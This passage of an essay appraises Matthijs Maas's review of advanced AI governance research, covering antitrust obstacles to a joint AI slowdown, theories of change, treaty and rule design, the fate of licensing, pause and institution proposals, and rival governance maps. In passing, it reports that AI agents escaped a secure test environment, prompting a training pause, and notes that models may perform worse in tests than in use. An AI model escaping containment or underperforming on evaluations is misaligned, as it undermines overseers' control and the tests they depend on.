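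The administration was unreceptive. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quoted Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Ferguson was giving his own opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration. The worry is reasonable. Belfield and Hua pointed out in 2022 that a badly structured agreement on chip security could shut out new entrants, and a joint slowdown could be designed, or misused, to do the same.

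An antitrust exemption may also be the wrong thing to ask for. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers a milder option, clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies. Guidance would help companies share test results or incident reports, but it would probably help less with a joint halt, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. A law requiring every developer to pause under stated conditions would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another.

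The review covers nearly every part of this dispute. Maas even lists class actions, as a way for activists to put pressure on labs, though here subscribers used one against a slowdown. The catalogue shows the range of options, including some that a specialist in one area would miss, and a thin entry, such as the one on antitrust reform, suggests that more work is needed. But the lists don't show that one government lever may prohibit an industry lever, or that the pathway depends on officials who dislike the idea. To judge an option's effectiveness, feasibility or priority, a reader needs a study of the particular case.

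### Four theories of change

To choose among so many options, people need a theory of change. Maas describes four:

- **Allan Dafoe** thinks research creates assets, such as technical solutions, trusted advisers and a shared understanding of risks, which later inform important decisions. He guesses that the papers and proposals themselves account for only about a fifth of the value of AI governance research, and so favours building a broad field.
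- **Jade Leung** focuses on two kinds of decision-maker: those who develop and deploy AI, and those who shape the conditions in labs, legislatures and markets. Her advice is to pick a few tractable proposals, put them in digestible form and get them to the small circle of people who matter.
- **Ben Garfinkel** gives three routes: become a decision-maker or get close to one, spread good ideas that decision-makers will pick up, or develop such ideas and make them credible.
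- **Seth Baum** lists five: improve today's AI governance, support the communities working on it, research future governance, design safer and more ethical systems, and improve the underlying conditions for governance.

Dafoe, Leung and Baum recommend different uses of the same money. In Dafoe's view, an early paper about antitrust and AI safety would matter less than the lawyer who wrote it, because the lawyer could advise a company or an official when the dispute arose. Leung would want the paper reduced to one request that a busy official could grant. Baum's list also allows for work on general conditions, such as how well government functions, that has little to do with AI.

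In September 2026, the idea of slowing AI development stalled because the president rejected it, even though it had reached the heads of four leading developers. This is awkward for any account in which the main task is persuading a small circle of people, because that circle has to include those with the power to block the idea.

None of the four meets Maas's standard for a theory of change, because they explain how research might influence decisions but not which decisions would make AI go well. Maas cites some attempts to describe success more concretely, including Holden Karnofsky's "nearcasting", which means working out what to do if transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. He concludes that much more work is needed.

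### Keeping rules usable as technology changes

Maas's policy heuristics include general advice, such as defining terms carefully and involving Global South states in negotiations. The most developed set concerns rules that must outlast the technology they were written for. During the Cold War, for instance, the US struggled to keep its export controls on fast computers up to date with the hardware.

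One approach is to change the rule. Formally amending a treaty is slow because states have to ratify the new text, so Maas also lists quicker methods, such as statements in which states explain how they read a treaty. Judges can adapt a rule without changing its words by interpreting old terms in light of new facts. Drafters can also plan for change, for example with a framework convention, in which states agree on general duties first and add detailed protocols later.

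Another suggestion is to combine "uncorrelated" instruments, meaning rules that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. For example, a law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computation will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less. A separate rule triggered by test results would catch some of those, though it could miss models that perform worse in tests than in use.

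Drafters can also use technology-neutral language or leave a term deliberately vague. For example, the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute at issue in the 2026 suit, was passed in 1890 with a broad ban on agreements in restraint of trade, and lawyers can apply it to AI labs without any amendment. But the companies can't be sure what it permits until a court rules, and that uncertainty may deter harmless cooperation.

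### What became of the proposals

Some of the proposals in Part III rely on existing law, such as liability for harm or the duty of states to review new weapons. The rest would introduce pauses, licensing, safety practices inside companies, controls on chips and data, domestic agencies, or international projects, treaties and organisations. Four of these now have enough of a record to follow up.

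**Licensing and registration.** Governments have adopted the milder parts of this idea. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Both laws give officials information, which was one of the three parts of the regime that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, but neither requires developers to obtain a licence before training or releasing a model.

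**Pauses and bans.** Maas lists pauses triggered by a dangerous capability, temporary halts to training above some threshold, and permanent bans on some kinds of AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe and the public strongly supports it. By September 2026 leading developers publicly favoured slowing down. Action so far has been narrower. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped a secure test environment. This resembles a pause triggered by a dangerous capability, except that OpenAI was acting alone.

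The proposal for a **European AI office** is the clearest success. The Commission set up the European AI Office in 2024, and the office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It differs from some earlier designs. Charlotte Stix, for example, had proposed an EU agency independent of political agendas, possibly with a mandate that did not coincide with election cycles, but the office is part of the Commission. It also relies partly on companies' cooperation, and Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The review deserves little credit for the office, since EU legislators were already debating one when the review appeared.

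**New international institutions.** Maas and Villalobos's companion report, the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, covers 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models:

- *Scientific consensus-building*, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Critics point out that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and that researchers often can't get data on digital technologies.
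- *Political consensus-building and norm-setting*, like the G7 or the UN climate conferences. A large membership tends to produce weak agreements, while a small one invites fights over who was left out.
- *Coordination of policy and regulation*, like the International Civil Aviation Organization. In one proposal, an international body would certify countries' AI oversight, and members would refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries.
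- *Enforcement of standards or restrictions*, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This has attracted many proposals, and also the objection that inspectors can't safeguard software as they do uranium.
- *Stabilisation and emergency response*, like the Financial Stability Board. By the time such a body reacted to a dangerous system, it might be too late.
- *International joint research*, like the physics laboratory CERN. The proposals range from an open scientific facility to a single organisation with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. A joint safety project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.
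- *Distribution of benefits and access*, like the vaccine alliance Gavi. Sharing advanced AI with poorer countries could also spread dangerous capabilities.

Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that they did not always assess whether a model works. They also warn that states have increasingly preferred to extend existing rules and bodies instead of creating new ones.

The UN has since tried the two least demanding models. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can inspect data centres or stop training runs. The panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, much like the IPCC's.

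An inspectorate would be much harder to build, and the IAEA precedent suggests it could take decades. States founded the IAEA in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and it gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. An AI agency that started in 2026 and developed at the same pace would gain comparable powers in 2066, sixteen years after the median expert forecast for AGI in the 2026 survey.

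## How the review has been used and how it compares with other maps

Citations probably understate how much people have used *Advanced AI Governance*, though nobody can say by how much. Maas compiled the review to help people find other people's work, and readers who use it that way have little reason to mention it. For example, someone who discovers Yonadav Shavit's chip-monitoring scheme in the review will probably cite Shavit, as Maas asks.

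The available count is also unreliable. In May 2024, Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research, counted four publications citing *Advanced AI Governance* but displayed only three on its page. Two were journal articles dated November 2021 and February 2022, well before the review came out in November 2023. The third was a preprint dated January 2023, but the page gives the same date for the review, so it may be a placeholder. The database may have matched some references to the wrong work. Even an accurate count from May 2024 would cover only the review's first six months.

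*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites the review and compares three manifesto-style texts. They come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments step in; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is most concerned with harm to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each text treats AI's future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. They would prefer governments to try policies on a small scale and revise them as results come in.

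Oldenburg and Papyshev don't use Maas's categories, but they cite him when they discuss an objection to this approach: some harms may be impossible to observe until it is too late, so precaution may be necessary even if it is speculative. They name Maas, Dafoe's 2018 agenda and two newer papers as examples of this view. This is a slightly odd use of Maas's review, since he says he doesn't endorse everything in it and also lists cases of premature regulation. They attribute the objection to "proponents of deterministic narratives", which doesn't suit Maas well either, since he defines the field as helping the world *choose* AI's role.

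Citations of Maas's other work do not count as uses of the review. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites his companion reports on metaphors and international institutions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists his later book. Introductory guides to AI governance quote his definition of the field as "the study and shaping of governance systems". The review uses almost the same wording, but the guides quote a text he wrote in 2022.

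There is little sign that other researchers have adopted the review's categories. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written for MIRI's technical governance team, came out eighteen months after the review and covers many of the same topics. It lists about 400 research questions and names the two earlier works most similar to it, neither of which is by Maas. This is weak evidence, because an agenda will naturally resemble other agendas more than it resembles a literature review.

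Maas also suggested that teachers could use the review to design a syllabus. The syllabus would list the chosen readings but might well leave out the review, so this use would also be hard to detect. It is unclear whether any course assigns the review itself.

### From parameters to scenarios

The right AI policy usually depends on several strategic parameters at once, so a list of them isn't enough for an official to choose a policy. *AI Clarity*, an early 2024 research agenda from Convergence Analysis, addresses this with scenario planning. The group's researchers collect scenarios others have proposed, select the parameters on which the scenarios differ, and combine different values of those parameters to generate more scenarios. They then test strategies in each scenario and look for those that reduce the risk in all the plausible ones.

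Convergence Analysis offers this as a complement to forecasting, which had not settled some basic disagreements. In a tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, superforecasters and experts debated for months without converging on the risk of human extinction from AI.

For example, planners could consider whether advanced AI arrives within ten years and whether its capabilities rise gradually or jump. These two parameters give four scenarios in which to compare policies. The entries below are rough judgments for illustration.

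| Scenario | Incident reports, with rules tightened later | New international inspectorate | Legal power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and gradual | Works if officials react quickly | Probably too late | Works, but may stop harmless runs |
| Soon and sudden | Too late | Probably too late | Works if the law is already in force |
| Later and gradual | Works | Could be ready | Works, but may stop harmless runs |
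| Later and sudden | Too late | Could be ready | Works if the law is already in force |

The legal power to stop a training run has some value in every scenario in the table, though it has a drawback where progress is gradual. Planners who are confident that progress will be gradual might prefer to rely on incident reports. Those who can't tell which scenario they are in have a reason to want the legal power as well.

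However, the number of scenarios grows quickly. Ten parameters with two values each give 1,024 combinations. Planners have to discard most of them, and to choose which to keep, they need some view of which are likely or important, so they can't avoid forecasting altogether. Convergence Analysis focused on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years, because society would have little time to prepare.

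The agenda may have drawn on Maas's review, but this is unproven. The review had already listed many parameters and strategies that would be useful for this work. However, the agenda's main text doesn't mention Maas, and choosing parameters is a routine step in scenario planning on any subject.

### The 2025 book

Oxford University Press published Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which has more than 600 pages and over 3,000 footnotes, in 2025. Chesterman (2026) writes in the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the book builds on a doctoral thesis Maas completed in 2021, so its origins are older than the literature review. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas describes the book, "along with some of my previous work", as an attempt at a one-stop shop for global AI governance, but he doesn't say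 which previous work he means.

Maas's review sets out other people's approaches and leaves the reader to choose among them, whereas his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* argues for a way of choosing. According to the abstract on the Institute for Law & AI's page for the book, its central claim is that many approaches to governing AI will be too static unless they adapt to three kinds of change: changes in how people use AI and how it affects society, changes that AI brings about in international law, and political changes among the institutions that govern AI.

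To analyze the social changes, Maas divides AI into four layers. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) lists them as techniques, capabilities, applications and impacts. In AI-written propaganda, for example, the technique is training a neural network on text, the capability is writing persuasively, the application is a political campaign, and the impact may be that voters stop trusting what they read. A ban on the technique would also prevent people from using AI to translate a letter. Maas proposes that regulators start with the impact and ask what kind of problem it is. He distinguishes six kinds, including security threats, ethical challenges and structural changes, and identifying the kind helps a regulator choose a suitable legal tool.

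AI can change the law by exposing gaps that lawmakers have to fill, taking over legal work that people used to do, or helping to erode a legal regime altogether. As an example of a gap, Chesterman notes that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, a definition that fits poorly with ships that steer themselves.

Maas expects many overlapping institutions to govern AI, and he thinks such a system can adapt better than a single global body. He proposes five steps for working with it:

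1. Examine where a new regime would come from and whether it is politically viable.
2. Map the institutions that already exist.
3. Track whether they are fragmenting or growing together.
4. Assess what that does to their effectiveness and legitimacy.
5. Design strategies to make the whole system more effective, resilient and coherent.

The book's five steps go further than the companion report on international institutions, which doesn't give a procedure for choosing between its seven models. But Chesterman points out that Maas declines to discuss "substantive values or goals for AI regimes" because these may change, so an official who followed all five steps would still need to decide what the new institution is for.

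Rayón-Viña mainly criticizes the book for treating political conflict, including who gains and loses from each reform, "relatively tangentially". Maas explains how AI disrupts the law, but says less about why anyone who benefits from secrecy or speed would accept limits. Rayón-Viña also doubts that many public administrations have the staff to apply such an elaborate framework, and finds the book too long, with too many subheadings.

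Chesterman has a related objection to the word "we", which he found more than 400 times in the book. He thinks it hides the differences between states, international institutions and companies. He also thinks Maas says very little about the shift of power from governments to the few firms that decide what frontier AI to build and when to release it.

Both critics are writing about the book, and their point about power applies less directly to the literature review. The review treats AI developers and chip suppliers as key actors and lists many levers for them, so it at least covers private power, though listing levers doesn't explain why a company would use them. Chesterman's complaint about coverage applies better to both works. The book has only a few pages on China and one substantive paragraph on the Global South, and the review's treatment of China's levers is similarly thin.

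### Three other maps

Researchers have mapped AI governance in several other ways, and a reader's choice of map should depend on the question.

*Responsible AI Governance*, by Batool, Zowghi and Bano (2024), is the closest to a conventional academic review. They searched five databases and search engines for English-language work from 2013 to 2023 that combined "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "governance". They found 2,918 papers, which they reduced to 225 and then to 61. They attribute the last cut to "snowballing", which is puzzling because snowballing means following citations to find more papers, and normally lengthens a list.

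They then checked whether each paper covers who governs, what they govern, when in a system's development they do it, and how. Only five of the 61 cover all four, and twenty deal with "how" but neglect the others. They classified 19 of the proposed solutions as organisational, eight as national and two as international. Healthcare is the most common field of application, with ten studies.

A hospital manager setting up a committee to oversee diagnostic software would find this map more useful than Maas's. It also gives a count of what the papers leave out, which Maas doesn't attempt. But the four questions suit organisations better than states. A treaty banning a type of weapon, for instance, doesn't need to specify a stage of software development.

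Batool and colleagues also excluded reports and book chapters, which rules out Dafoe's research agenda, the European study of environmental hazards and Maas's own review. Their search terms would also miss almost all histories of nuclear inspections, since few mention AI. They planned to extend their analysis to white papers and company frameworks, which would cover some of the missing work.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) maps unsolved technical problems on a grid. The grid crosses four targets of governance (data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment) with the capacities that governance requires, such as assessing a system, getting access to it, verifying claims about it, and keeping it secure. Each cell contains open research questions.

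The grid's cell for verification and computing power, for example, includes the problem of checking what a developer has used its chips for. In Maas's terms, Shavit's monitoring scheme is a policy product, ready to show to a key actor. The grid presents the same scheme as dependent on technical questions that somebody has to answer before a government can rely on it. An engineer looking for a useful project would therefore get more from the grid. It draws on more technical expertise than one lawyer could have, because it has 33 authors, including Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel, whose work Maas catalogues. But someone who wants to know whether a rival state would accept the monitoring or a court would uphold it needs the cases and legal options in Maas's review.

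The largest of these maps covers laws, standards and other governance documents instead of research. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) presented a pilot in October 2025 that sorted more than 950 documents by the risks, actors and industries they cover. Most of the team belong to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. They worked with two researchers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which keeps AGORA, the source archive for the documents. An April 2026 update, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covers more than 1,000 documents and adds details such as their legislative status.

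Language models sort the documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a test of the method that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are less than 1% of the collection, so the test could miss errors the models make on unusual kinds of document.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the risks covered by the most documents include security vulnerabilities, governance failures, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered include AI welfare, risks from many AI systems interacting, the concentration of power, and environmental harm. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the archive consists mostly of English-language documents proposed by US government bodies, most of them federal, so these results don't describe the world's laws.

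Maas's review doesn't score existing rules and bills, so it can't show which risks they neglect. The MIT and CSET map does, but it includes an idea only once someone has put it into a governance document. A legislator who sees from the map that few documents deal with the concentration of power could turn to Maas for proposals, such as the windfall clause. Other researchers can also reuse the map's scores as data, as *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) did within a year of the pilot. Someone would have to code Maas's lists by hand before they could be reused in the same way.

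### Criticism of the method

Nobody appears to have published a critique of the literature review, but this is only weak evidence of approval because few works seem to discuss it.

Maas can be criticized for not giving a repeatable search procedure. He also worked largely alone and didn't grade the quality of his sources, so his lists can include a forum post next to a peer-reviewed article without indicating which has better evidence.

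Maas defends the review as a preliminary survey, meant to organize sources by topic rather than discuss each in detail. He invited others to write "spin-offs" that examine individual sections in depth. The comparison with Batool and colleagues supports him to some extent, since their stricter procedure excludes much of the literature that people in advanced AI governance read. But a researcher can search reports and forums systematically too. Maas could have named the sites he searched, recorded the dates, and given reasons for rejecting borderline works without narrowing his scope.

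A researcher could also use an independent bibliography to roughly check Maas's estimate that he captured at most about 70% of the work on many questions. They would take the works in it that meet his criteria and appeared before November 2023, and count how many are in the review. If 140 out of 200 were there, the review's estimated coverage would be 70%. The 61 papers that Batool and colleagues selected are a possible starting point, although a low overlap might only reflect their interest in how organisations manage AI. A list by someone from Maas's own circle would probably omit works he also missed, making the review look more complete than it is.
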